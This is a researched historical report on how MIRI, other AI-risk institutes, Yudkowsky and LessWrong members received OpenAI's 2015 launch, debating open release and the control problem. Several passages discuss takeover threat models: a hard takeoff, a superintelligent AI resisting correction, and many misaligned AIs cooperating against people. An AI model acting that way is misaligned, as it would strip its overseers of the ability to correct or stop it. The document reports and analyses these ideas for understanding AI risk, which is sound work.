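# How AI-risk organizations and writers received OpenAI's launch in December 2015

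## What OpenAI announced, and who in the AI-risk community was listening

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that began as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders announced it on 11 December 2015, with $1 billion in pledges from Elon Musk and other backers in the technology business, and said its goal was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole. Fortune (2026) reported that, after a recent restructuring, the nonprofit owns 26 percent of the business and Microsoft owns 27 percent.

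When OpenAI launched, the AI-risk community was a small network of organizations, forums and writers that had spent years arguing that advanced AI might end human life. Its members worked at a few institutes in Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge and Boston and debated one another on a handful of websites. OpenAI's founders shared at least part of their worry and had far more money than any of them, so the community had to decide quickly what to make of the new organization. The first reactions ranged from a public welcome by Nate Soares, who headed the Berkeley institute, to a long essay by the blogger Scott Alexander against giving powerful AI away.

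Much of the disagreement concerned open release, which means publishing research, code or systems so that anyone can use them. Open release looks like a remedy if the main danger is that one company or government gets hold of powerful AI and keeps it. But if the main danger is the control problem, the difficulty of making a very capable AI do what its makers intend and accept correction, then giving everyone the technology before anyone has solved that problem creates more places where things can go wrong.

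### The launch post

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever signed the post in which OpenAI (2015) introduced itself. Brockman, the chief technology officer, had held the same job at the payments company Stripe. Sutskever, the research director, came from Google and was a leading specialist in deep learning. Instead of writing a new algorithm for each problem, deep learning researchers design a network that adjusts itself to the data. The post listed seven more founding engineers and scientists, including Andrej Karpathy and John Schulman, and five advisers, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Musk co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman, the president of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups.

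Altman, Brockman and Musk were also donors, along with the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, the Indian software company Infosys, and Y Combinator's research wing. Together they had committed the $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" in the next few years. Newspapers and blogs mostly repeated the large number. Adam Lashinsky was more careful, writing in Fortune on 14 December 2015 that the founders would spend "up to" $1 billion and would raise their spending slowly. Even a tiny fraction of that sum was a lot of money in this field. In August, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a survey of the field by the charity evaluator GiveWell, had put the yearly budgets of the institutes in Berkeley and Oxford at about $1 million each, so one percent of the pledge would have funded both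 for five years.

In their case for founding the laboratory, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that AI systems were impressive but narrow, and that researchers would probably keep reducing their limits until, in the extreme case, machines matched people at virtually every intellectual task. Nobody could predict when, because the field had a history of surprises in both directions. People once expected that a program good enough to win at chess would show the way to human-level intelligence, and it didn't. Deep learning, after decades of exploration, had suddenly started to produce outstanding results in image recognition, speech recognition and translation. Brockman and Sutskever therefore wanted a leading research institution in place by the time human-level AI came within reach, one that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest." They reasoned that OpenAI could put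 the public first because, as a nonprofit, it had no investors to repay.

Brockman and Sutskever wrote only one clause about danger, saying that human-level AI might do society damage that was hard to imagine "if built or used incorrectly." That wording covers both design accidents and deliberate misuse, so readers worried about the control problem could find their concern in it. The announcement did not mention human extinction or superintelligence, the usual name for an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task. The published plan was for capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more. It included no work on the control problem and no alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. Most people in 2015 still called that AI safety or Friendly AI research.

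OpenAI also promised less openness than its name might suggest. It committed firmly to sharing its patents, "if any," with the world, but said only that it would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code. This left the decision to publish with the researchers and OpenAI, and the post included no rule for results that someone might consider too dangerous to publish.

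### "As is possible safely"

In the version of the launch post now on OpenAI's site, the founders write that they believe AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible." People who copied that sentence in December 2015 recorded a different ending, which bears directly on open release: "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely."

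Soares quoted the longer ending in MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015), posted on 11 December, the day of the launch. Conn (2015) reproduced it the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, a repost of the entire text on the Future of Life Institute's website. It also appears in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, published the next day, and in Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel*. Four publications are unlikely to have added the same word by mistake, so the longer ending is almost certainly what OpenAI first published.

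There is one exception. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), a news item of 11 December, has "as possible." But its writer quoted loosely, joining two phrases from different parts of the post with an ellipsis and in the reverse of their original order, and may have trimmed the ending as well. (Two versions could also have been online on the same day. The other copies make that less likely, though they don't rule it out.)

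OpenAI removed the word "safely" some time between December 2015 and June 2026, and the copies do not allow a more precise date. OpenAI made at least one routine change to the page after the launch. Conn's copy of the post ends with an email address and the Twitter name @open_ai, while OpenAI's own page omits the address and gives the name as @OpenAI. It is unclear whether "safely" was removed in the same edit, or what the motive was, if there was one.

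The mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings are separate from the launch post and don't show when the post was edited. The programmer Simon Willison, who compared the filings, quotes the 2016 statement as expressing a wish to help the world build safe AI technology and promising to make AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible." OpenAI has since changed that statement six times in nine filings, by Fortune's count, and the 2025 form no longer mentions safety.

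The missing word, "safely", matters most for reading the first reactions fairly. It was a hedge that made safety a limit on how widely OpenAI would spread its technology, with no indication of who would set that limit. People who welcomed OpenAI in December 2015 could see the limit in the founding text, and those who criticized it for planning to give everything away were either disregarding the word or judging that the limit would not hold.

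### Many AIs or one

Brockman and Sutskever did not explain in the post why wide distribution would be good. Musk and Altman gave some of the reasoning the same day, in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy. The Kurzweil Library, which quoted one reply from each of them, credits the interview to Medium, the blogging platform. (Later writers sometimes attach it to Wired: Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, has Musk speaking to "Wired's Steven Levy.")

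Musk thought the best protection against misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI." If everyone had it, he argued, no single person or small group could use it to dominate the rest. Levy objected, "If I'm Dr. Evil and I use it, won't you be empowering me?"

Altman answered by comparing AIs to humans. Most humans are good, he said, and their collective force contains the bad ones. He thought it far more likely that "many, many AIs" would similarly work to stop the occasional bad actor than that there would be a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. If there were only one such system and it went "off the rails" or fell into Dr. Evil's hands, the world would have nothing to counteract it. Altman therefore saw a large number of AIs as protection against both accidents and misuse. Greenspun later gave a similar account, in which the founders had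 considered whether a few systems or many independent ones would be safer, and chose many because the systems would check and balance one another.

The analogy with human society depends on two conditions. The first is that the AIs in Altman's picture are roughly equal in strength, since humans can contain a criminal only because no criminal is a billion times stronger than the police. Many in the AI-risk community doubted that this would hold. They feared a hard takeoff, a jump from below-human to far-above-human AI too quick for people to test or respond. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) illustrates the idea with a hypothetical AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1, leaving readers to imagine it on February 1. The first system to take off would have no peers to hold it in check, however many people owned last month's version. The second condition is that the good majority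 of AIs do what their good owners want, which assumes that somebody has solved the control problem. Altman's quoted reply is a judgment about which future is "far more likely" and contains no argument for slow progress, so it gave readers who expected a hard takeoff no reason to change their minds.

### The listeners

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, was the oldest of the organizations that responded. It began as the Singularity Institute and, according to its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), spent its first twelve years largely on building a movement through an annual conference, LessWrong and other programs. It then changed its name and, from 2013, turned to mathematical research on Friendly AI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Luke Muehlhauser ran it from 2011 until Soares took over in 2015.

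LessWrong is a public forum about reasoning well. Because of its origins, AI risk was a regular topic there, and many people who wrote about the subject elsewhere had started on the forum. One of them was Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog, Slate Star Codex, had readers well beyond LessWrong.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied AI as one of several technologies that might destroy civilization. It worked on both policy and technical questions. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was a newer group in the Boston area, founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark and four others. It organized conferences, open letters and grants more than it did its own research.

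The audience also included effective altruists, who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some had concluded that AI risk deserved a share of both. Their main public discussion site was the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Why they expected something of OpenAI

A year and a half earlier, these people would have had little reason to hope for a sympathetic hearing from a rich new AI laboratory. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to change that. He argued that a machine far more capable than humans might pursue a badly specified goal, that it would resist attempts to correct it, and that people might get only one chance to get it right. Bostrom was an Oxford professor, his treatment of the control problem was long and sober, and people in the technology business read it, though not all of them agreed. Lashinsky recounted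 in Fortune that at the TED conference in March 2015, Bostrom warned against trusting our ability to keep a superintelligent genie in its bottle, and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni replied that AI would empower people, not exterminate them.

FLI then brought the two sides together at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), it admitted no press and kept all talks private unless the speaker agreed otherwise, to make candor easier. About 80 people came. The Future of Humanity Institute reported afterwards that much of its staff attended and that Bostrom gave a talk on the road ahead for research on superintelligence safety. By the end, "essentially everyone" had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial, according to Conn (2015), in *2015*, a review of FLI's year.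 Conn also claims that relatively few AI researchers had thought about safety beforehand, but this is the organizer's own account of its event, and the letter was worded broadly enough for a researcher to sign without sharing Bostrom's fears. Still, thousands more people signed it later, and respected researchers had now put their names to a subject that many in the field had thought disreputable.

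Musk attended the conference and, when it ended, announced a $10 million gift to FLI for research grants. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, carried by Robohub as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), and he agreed with them. CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, wrote that most of the money would go to technical research on AI and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy. Musk was an adviser to CSER, which had helped to organize the meeting.

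Musk's gift went to several of the people who would soon have to form a view of OpenAI. FLI received nearly 300 applications and on 1 July named 37 teams that would share $7 million, part of it from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker close to the effective altruists. FHI and the Cambridge centre together got £1 million of that. The University of Oxford claimed in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human machines. Five months later Musk was co-chair of OpenAI, which had pledges of $1 billion. FLI and FHI had both recently accepted his money when OpenAI launched, which is useful to know when reading what either of them published about it.

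OpenAI's founders also had personal ties to the AI-risk community. According to Conn, Sutskever spoke at an FLI dinner for journalists in San Francisco in June, and Musk sat on a panel that summer with Bostrom, Soares and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell at a conference of effective altruists. OpenAI launched during the week of the largest technical conference on AI, in Montreal, where FLI staff had helped organize a symposium on the social effects of machine learning. The reporter for MIT Technology Review noticed there that many researchers were starting to think about the long-term implications of their work, but added that most of the program was still about new algorithms, "hardly the kind of thing" to make anyone fear for humanity.

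The most specific reason for hope was a post on Altman's own blog from early 2015, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Altman thought other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He thought a machine was more likely to be indifferent to people than malevolent, and would wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He wrote that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted, and that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical." Any regular reader of LessWrong would have recognized the argument. Altman also called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic.

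In his second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the post to the first week of March. He wanted governments to monitor the groups working on such AI and have companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, he suggested, governments might require developers to work on computers disconnected from any network, have a human approve each round of self-improvement, and submit parts of their code to outside review. He doubted that such measures would stop anything except accidental errors. He also wanted money for safety research, and he thanked several people for reading his drafts, including Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, and "especially" Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher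 who later worked at OpenAI and then co-founded its rival Anthropic.

This second essay is hard to square with the launch post. In March Altman wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys," because what happened with the first superhuman system seemed so important. In December he preferred to give everyone the technology and rely on the good actors to outnumber the bad. The two views are compatible if many laboratories reach the goal at about the same time, but that assumption is weakest if progress suddenly becomes very fast. In March he had also written that the research needed to make regulation workable was "almost entirely separate" from the ordinary work of getting AI to function. The launch post described only the ordinary work, which gave pessimists in the AI-risk community reason to worry, though optimists could assume that Altman would see to the other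 research too.

The founders had another motive, which was not yet public. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The message is the earliest in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails that became public after the two men fell out and went to court. It shows that Altman was thinking about AI as a race, in which each developer gains by spending less time on safety, or at least about who would finish first. People who commented on OpenAI in December 2015 could suspect this, since the laboratory had just hired a prominent researcher away from Google, but they had not seen the emails.

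## MIRI's public welcome and its correction in 2021

Nate Soares, then in his first year as head of MIRI, published its response to OpenAI on the day of the launch. He welcomed the new laboratory and did not criticize it. In November 2021 he struck out the warmest sentence of the post and added a note saying that he had felt a good deal of pessimism at the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, has since described the launch as a catastrophe. MIRI expressed neither view publicly when OpenAI launched.

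### What Soares wrote on the day

The post rounded up good news at the end of a busy year. Soares began with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Cambridge was launching with three other universities and a grant of $15 million over ten years. He also mentioned a joint Cambridge and Oxford research centre that was hiring its first fellows, a mathematician who would join MIRI the next day, and MIRI's winter fundraiser, which was close to its first target. He then turned to "the biggest news," OpenAI. He quoted its mission, which still included the word "safely," and responded in three sentences.

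Soares first told readers that he had been talking with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman "as their team has come together." He didn't claim to have advised them or approved their plan, and he didn't reveal what they discussed. But the remark gave the rest of the paragraph more authority, since readers would assume he knew things about OpenAI that the announcement left out. It also means the launch didn't surprise him, so if he left out something that worried MIRI, the reason was probably not a lack of time to think about it.

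Soares added that Altman and Brockman had "expressed a keen interest in making sure that AI has a positive impact." He was reporting what they had told him without vouching for it, and almost any AI company could have claimed such a general interest. He did not attribute to either man anything as specific as the fears Altman had described on his blog earlier that year.

In the same sentence he switched from "I" to "we" and said MIRI was "looking forward to future collaborations between our teams." He didn't name a project, a date or anyone who would do the work. This was a friendly expectation, but a reader could easily take it for a plan. In an online discussion of the launch, one person said that, according to Soares, there "will be some collaboration" between OpenAI and MIRI.

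He later struck the third sentence. Its first half, "I'm excited to see OpenAI joining the space," is unhedged. This would have been an ordinary courtesy from most people in technology, but it was more surprising from the head of MIRI, because if the control problem is hard and unsolved, a rich laboratory that speeds up AI leaves less time to solve it.

The second half contains the post's only prediction. Soares was optimistic that OpenAI's entrance would result in "promising new AI alignment research in addition to AI capabilities research." He didn't give a probability or say how much alignment research he expected, or whether it would keep pace with capabilities research. His wording also left open whether OpenAI would do the alignment research itself or prompt other people to do it. Still, he went further than the founders, whose launch post described no alignment research, so his optimism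 must have rested on the private conversations or on a general hope about the people involved.

Taken literally, the prediction came true within a year. In an online Q&A with the public in October 2016, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, listed the outside researchers whose alignment work he was following. Three of them, Dario Amodei, John Schulman and Paul Christiano, were by then at OpenAI, and Bourgon called Christiano a long-time MIRI collaborator. The three had just written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with others, and Soares suggested in the same session that this paper might mark the point at which AI researchers became comfortable discussing such concerns openly.

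### What he left out

Soares did not discuss a race between developers or open release, although he quoted OpenAI's promise to distribute AI broadly. Both subjects mattered to MIRI's work, because developers in a hurry, or careless ones with a free copy of the technology, would be unlikely to wait for the slow mathematical research that MIRI thought necessary.

MIRI's staff did have opinions on these questions, and they gave some of them in the answers of October 2016. Asked how MIRI would get its results into use, Bourgon wrote that ideally the world would coordinate on building AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks), "perhaps via a single collaborative project." This was nearly the opposite of the "many, many AIs" Altman had favoured on launch day. Bourgon also warned that a design for a controllable AI might show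 people how to build an uncontrollable one, in which case MIRI would have to be more careful about sharing it.

These answers came ten months after the launch and from a different person, so they don't prove that Soares disagreed with OpenAI's founders in December 2015. But they make it likely that MIRI and OpenAI differed on important points of strategy from the start. The post gave no sign of such differences.

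### OpenAI in MIRI's newsletters

The newsletters that followed were much less enthusiastic, mainly because they were lists of links. In McCaleb and Bensinger (2016), Rob Bensinger's January 2016 newsletter follows a short appeal by the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, a MIRI donor. Bensinger reported, without giving an opinion, that Altman and Musk had brought together leading AI researchers to form a $1 billion nonprofit. He linked to Andrej Karpathy's explanation of its plans and to background from its two chairmen. The item appeared between a magazine article about AI safety researchers and an essay in which the chairman of Google's parent company called for best practices in AI.

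McCaleb's appeal did not mention OpenAI, but he defended MIRI in terms that OpenAI had just used for itself, which suggests that in December 2015 one could admire both organizations for the same reason. He wrote that MIRI, as a nonprofit, was "free from profit obligations," and that its independence would lead to safer and more neutral results.

MIRI's *February 2016 Newsletter* (2016), which the Future of Life Institute reposted as *MIRI's February 2016 Newsletter* (2016), announced a $75,000 grant to work with Stuart Russell on corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. The newsletter's list of links described OpenAI as "a new Elon-Musk-backed AI research nonprofit" and noted that it had answered questions on Reddit. The list also included an argument by Victoria Krakovna that people worried about AI safety should consider becoming AI researchers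 themselves, and readers who agreed with her would have had reason to apply for a job at a place like OpenAI.

*MIRI May 2016 Newsletter* (2016), which the Future of Life Institute carried, gave OpenAI only half a line, linking to a Wired article called "Inside OpenAI" alongside another about Facebook. The larger news was about MIRI's own research. Half the team would now look for ways to specify goals and guard against errors in advanced systems inspired by neural networks, the kind of system that OpenAI was building. The newsletter did not present this as a response to OpenAI or mention the collaborations that Soares had looked forward to in December.

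None of these items is evidence that MIRI was publicly alarmed. They don't show that it was still enthusiastic either, because a one-line link in a newsletter seldom expresses a judgment.

### The note of November 2021

Soares's note is at the foot of the original post on MIRI's website. It refers to a single "struck sentence," which must be the one about excitement and optimism, because his second point is about how that sentence joined alignment research to capabilities research. He left the sentence legible and did not change the account of his talks with Altman and Brockman or the hope for collaboration, so the note corrects one sentence without withdrawing the post.

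According to the note, the sentence is "potentially misleading" about his state of mind in 2015 in two respects. First, he remembered feeling "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" about OpenAI but writing the sentence "only from the optimism."

The other is an ambiguity. Soares says he meant roughly that OpenAI is mainly a capabilities organization, but that he hoped it would do a good amount of alignment research too. He says he accidentally allowed another reading, on which he hoped to see plenty of both kinds of research. The 2015 wording does permit both readings. On the one he intended, "in addition to AI capabilities research" mentions what OpenAI would do anyway, and he is hopeful only about the alignment research. On the other, the head of an institute devoted to the control problem appears to welcome faster progress in AI.

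The intended meaning is plausible, since Soares had quoted from OpenAI's launch post and almost certainly knew what the laboratory was for. But the 2021 paraphrase includes the word "mainly," which the 2015 sentence did not. Had he written in December 2015 that OpenAI was mainly a capabilities organization, he would have given his readers a fairly clear warning along with the welcome.

Soares's recollection may be unreliable. He hedged it himself with "IIRC" ("if I recall correctly"), and he was describing a mood from six years earlier without citing any email, diary or conversation from the time. Later events could also have darkened the memory. Amodei, Christiano and other alignment researchers, who had made his prediction come true, had by then left OpenAI. The general outlook at MIRI was bleak, and in September 2021 Yudkowsky told a group of colleagues and guests that he considered the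 situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. Among colleagues with that outlook, remembering early doubts would be natural, and more comfortable than remembering having been pleased.

On the other hand, the note does Soares little credit. He admits that he published a misleading statement about a matter at the centre of MIRI's work and left it uncorrected for six years. He does not claim to have foreseen what OpenAI became, and he includes "some cautious optimism" in his account, which someone trying to look prescient would probably have left out. Mixed feelings would also be natural for someone who believed that the control problem was unsolved and had just watched $1 billion go to a new AI laboratory.

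The note is therefore good evidence that Soares had doubts in December 2015, but weak evidence of how large they were. "A bunch" sounds like more than "some," but it doesn't give a proportion. He didn't warn anyone in the post, so a donor, job applicant or journalist who consulted MIRI's website that month would have found only the welcome.

### Why he might have written only the optimistic half

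Soares does not explain in the note why he left out the pessimism. The simplest explanation is courtesy. He had been in friendly talks with two of the founders, and he was writing a cheerful post about a good month on the day they launched, so he may not have wanted to tell new colleagues that they might be making things worse. This is plausible, but the only source for it is the tone of the post.

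There is better evidence that MIRI wanted influence over laboratories like OpenAI. In the post, MIRI looked forward to collaborations, and the answers of October 2016 show how much its strategy depended on good relations. Bensinger said that MIRI's outreach now consisted largely of talking with AI groups and preparing for joint research. Bourgon thought that if MIRI made a breakthrough, the leading teams would be eager to adopt it, since MIRI was on good terms with many of them and most were "fairly safety-conscious." Soares wrote that most of the actions he thought necessary were aimed at changing the course of the AI field. This strategy gave MIRI an obvious reason not to start its relationship with a powerful laboratory by criticizing it in public.

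Other people concerned about AI risk held back for similar reasons. In a 2021 online debate about OpenAI, one participant recalled once acting as if there were "a benevolent conspiracy" that worked out which conversations could usefully influence the politics of AI, and therefore keeping quiet in public. The participant had since changed position and wanted open discussion. This account makes tactical silence a more plausible explanation, but it is not evidence about Soares in particular, and neither are the 2016 answers. Those answers establish the strategy, but its influence on this sentence is an inference.

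The least flattering possibility is that MIRI praised OpenAI to help its own fundraiser, but no source gives this as the motive. It also isn't clear that praise would have helped MIRI raise money. Soares mentioned the fundraiser in the same post, and the December newsletter from MIRI (2015) gave 31 December as its closing date. McCaleb and Bensinger reported that 176 people gave $351,411. Donors who heard that a billion-dollar laboratory was about to produce promising alignment research might well have concluded that MIRI no longer needed them. Soares accepted this logic in October 2016, when he wrote that he would think MIRI less important if academia and industry turned out to be doing the research he expected them to neglect. If MIRI had been thinking only of money, it would have had as much reason to dwell on OpenAI's shortcomings.

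Soares may also have had less to hide than he later thought, and may simply have been hopeful on 11 December 2015. The note cannot rule this out, because it relies on the memory in question.

In 2022, Soares and Yudkowsky publicly supported OpenAI's decision to publish its plan for alignment research and said in the same announcement that they disagreed with the plan. By then MIRI and OpenAI had known each other for seven years, and MIRI had much less to lose by being frank.

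### Yudkowsky at the time

Soares wrote for MIRI in 2015, but most people associate MIRI with Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who was a senior researcher there in early 2016. According to TIME, he is one of the founders of the field of AI alignment. He has warned for more than two decades that powerful AI could kill everyone.

Little is known about how Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI at the time. MIRI's February 2016 newsletter mentions OpenAI's question session on Reddit and adds in parentheses that Yudkowsky "also chimes in." He therefore commented in public within two months of the launch, in a discussion where OpenAI's researchers took part, but the newsletter doesn't say what he wrote. "Chimes in" would be an odd way to describe a declaration that OpenAI had doomed humanity, though newsletters often use a light tone for serious things. There is no known condemnation of the launch by Yudkowsky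 from 2015 or 2016.

### Yudkowsky's later accounts

By 2021 he was condemning the launch without reservation. In a Twitter thread that began as an argument about billionaires' social status, he wrote that it had "trashed humanity's chances of survival." He said that nobody involved could reasonably claim to have done anything else as important, and that the net effect of their lives was their share of the harm from the launch, "plus a rounding error." He also thought the launch had damaged a "nascent spirit of cooperation" in AI.

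In these tweets, Yudkowsky judges the consequences of OpenAI's launch. The quoted passages don't show whether he formed this view in 2015 or during the six years after. Soares also added his correction in 2021, but his note mentions neither Yudkowsky nor the tweets.

People who cared about AI risk argued over whether the verdict was fair. One person who broadly agreed with it pointed out that because of OpenAI, the world had two leading laboratories trying to build AGI, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, and that two are harder to coordinate than one. The same person said OpenAI had strengthened the belief that AI research should be available to everybody, which would make it harder for any laboratory to keep a dangerous result to itself, but conceded that a race might have been inevitable, in which case founding OpenAI may not have mattered much. Others doubted there had been much cooperation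 to destroy, or noted that OpenAI had employed some of the best people in alignment research.

The events of 2015 give some support to both camps. The Puerto Rico conference and its open letter were signs of a cooperative spirit, but Altman's email to Musk about Google shows that one of OpenAI's founders was thinking competitively more than six months before the launch. OpenAI was a product of this rivalry, though it may also have made it worse.

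Yudkowsky's next account, which is about his own feelings, appears to come from a 2023 podcast. Quotewise, a collection of quotations, prints it without a date or the name of a program, but it mentions ChatGPT, which places it after November 2022. He recalls a conference about how to prevent an AI disaster and claims that "what came out of that conference was OpenAI," which he considers close to the worst possible response. In his view, the founders had misunderstood the problem. They worried that a secret elite would get hold of AI and so proposed to open everything up and speed everything up, when the real trouble was that nobody knew how to build it safely. He remembers thinking in 2015, "So this is what humanity will elect to do." He says he cried late at night and then went back to fighting until he had run out of things to try.

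The conference sounds like the one in Puerto Rico. Saying that OpenAI came out of it is at best a simplification, since Altman wanted to get ahead of Google. Yudkowsky is more accurate about the founders' reasoning, since Musk did worry about a small group dominating everyone else. But Altman had argued that having many AIs would protect against accidents too, which is an answer to Yudkowsky's problem, though not one Yudkowsky would have accepted. OpenAI also never quite promised to make everything open.

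In October 2025 he gave the memory a date. "That was the day I realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive this," he told the journalist Ezra Klein, as quoted by Big Think, which identifies the day as that of OpenAI's launch. (The more dramatic statement that the world ended for him that day is Big Think's wording.)

The three accounts do not contradict one another, but they become more personal as they get further from the event. In 2021 Yudkowsky judged what the launch had done, some two years later he remembered despairing over it in 2015, and in 2025 he remembered a particular day of realization. The change may only reflect what he was talking about each time, since an argument about billionaires calls for a different answer than a long interview about one's life. But memories also often change this way when people retell them, with a gloomy few months turning into a single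 moment. The agreement among the accounts doesn't help to decide between these explanations, because Yudkowsky gave all three after the outcome he feared had begun to look more likely to him.

Yudkowsky's known conduct in 2016 fits either version. He was still at MIRI, and in October Bourgon reported that Yudkowsky and the writer Sam Harris were discussing a book or a recorded dialogue. He might have done this whether he had already despaired and then, in his words, "picked myself up and fought", or had not yet despaired. His comments in the Reddit thread are the obvious place to look for firmer evidence, because he wrote them within weeks of the launch and addressed them to OpenAI's staff. Without them, the only evidence that he despaired in December 2015 is his own word, and unlike Soares, he has no published statement from the day of the launch to check it against.

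## The LessWrong discussion of the launch

Members of LessWrong recorded their first thoughts about OpenAI more fully than Soares or Yudkowsky did. On 11 December 2015, the day of the launch, a member called Baughn posted a link to the announcement, which drew 49 comments. Most of the commenters assumed that advanced AI could be dangerous. They disagreed about whether a rich laboratory that gave away its results would reduce or increase the danger, and several said they couldn't tell yet.

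Much of the discussion probably took place in the first week. One member mentioned that MIRI was running a fundraiser "right now," which dates that comment to no later than 31 December, when the fundraiser ended. Nobody cited Scott Alexander's essay against open release, although it would have been an obvious source once he linked it on LessWrong on 17 December.

### A count of the comments

This report counts a comment as worried if the commenter criticized OpenAI's plan or objected to an argument for it. A comment is favourable if the commenter gave a reason to welcome the plan or defended the founders, and undecided if the commenter weighed both sides or declined to judge. The remaining comments took no stance on OpenAI. They include questions, jokes, facts about the donors and a long digression on nuclear weapons.

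By these rules, 12 comments were worried, 7 were favourable, 7 were undecided and 23 took no stance. A person who wrote several comments is counted several times. Some of the sorting is debatable. Three of the favourable comments only defended the founders' grasp of the subject or guessed at their reasoning, and a stricter count would leave four. One of the undecided comments, however, leaned towards approval. Worried comments outnumber favourable ones either way, but in the first count they are less than half of the 26 worried, favourable and undecided comments combined. None of the favourable comments was as warm as Soares's post on MIRI's website.

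### How the top comment changed

The member who wrote the comment at the top of the thread revised it at least twice. The original version was a mild complaint that OpenAI seemed to be planning a lot of deep learning research and would make the results freely available, which didn't sound to this member like a way to speed up Friendly AI relative to AI as a whole. It ended, "I hope they've thought this through."

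The author then added a harsher line: "It continues to look like they don't know what they're doing." This was probably a response to Steven Levy's interview with Musk and Altman, since someone replied that the interview was "indeed worrying" and that some of the answers were surprising. Another member objected that the author was treating a disagreement with the founders' approach as proof of their incompetence. The author accepted this, changed the line again to call OpenAI's strategy possibly "counterproductive," and noted the change.

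The objection was fair. The founders might have understood the control problem and still judged wide distribution the better option, and a short interview was weak evidence that they hadn't understood it. The final wording is also more useful than the wording it replaced, because other people can check a claim about a strategy.

Another member was angrier about the interview and saw "no sign" in it that Musk and Altman had read Bostrom or understood the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself faster and faster. Someone answered that Musk had read Bostrom's book and had repeatedly agreed with its main points in public. Altman had also praised the book on his blog. A third person suggested that the founders probably expected a slower takeoff, which is compatible with understanding the concept. These replies answered the charge of ignorance but left open whether the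 founders had drawn the right conclusion from what they had read.

### Why members worried

The original complaint in the top comment was about the speed of progress toward human-level AI relative to progress on the control problem. Suppose that researchers need 30 years to solve the control problem and the field as a whole needs 40 years to build human-level AI, which leaves a margin of ten years. If a new laboratory cuts the 40 years to 25 and contributes nothing to the control problem, human-level AI arrives five years before the control problem is solved. If it halves both figures, a margin of five years remains. (These numbers are illustrative; no one in the thread offered any.) On this view, a laboratory can do harm by publishing good, honest research that nobody misuses. The launch post described no work on the control problem, which gave the worry some support.

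A member who called open release a "terrible, terrible, terrible idea" was thinking of misuse instead. People could ask a capable AI how to make chemical or biological weapons, break into computer systems or build tiny self-copying machines, and it might also be very good at running scams. The member argued that some attacks have no defence and that defending against others usually costs far more than attacking. For example, protecting buildings from bombs means guarding all of them, while a bomber can choose the least protected one.

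This objection directly answers Musk's case for wide access. Equal access makes people safe from one another only if defending is about as easy as attacking. In the passages that members quoted, Musk gave no reason to think this is true of AI, and the member who objected showed only that it is false of some other technologies. But the burden of proof was arguably on the people who proposed to give the technology away, since they could not take it back if they were wrong.

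Others made the same point with comparisons. One likened the plan to giving everybody a nuclear reactor and instructions for making a bomb. Another likened it to preventing biological attacks by giving everyone equal access to bioweapons, but added, "Not entirely fair, I know." Altman's reply to Levy about Dr. Evil led a member to joke that if a villain's machine turned the planet into grey goo, somebody else's machine would presumably turn the goo a nicer colour.

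Two members objected to the idea that many AIs would keep one another in check. One pointed out that free software doesn't make its users equally powerful, because whoever owns the most processors can run the largest "AI farm." The other argued that if giving an AI human values is much harder than making it intelligent, then many strong AIs built at around the same time would probably all have the wrong values. They might restrain one another, or even cooperate, without any benefit to people. The second argument is more serious because it applies even if progress is slow and computing power is evenly spread.

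One member thought the world now had too many projects trying to build friendly AI. They might produce systems with slightly different versions of friendliness that would then go to war, as followers of two branches of one religion have done. The member wanted a single person or organization to control all such work, or at least to issue safety guidelines, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. To this member, MIRI and Bostrom seemed the logical choice.

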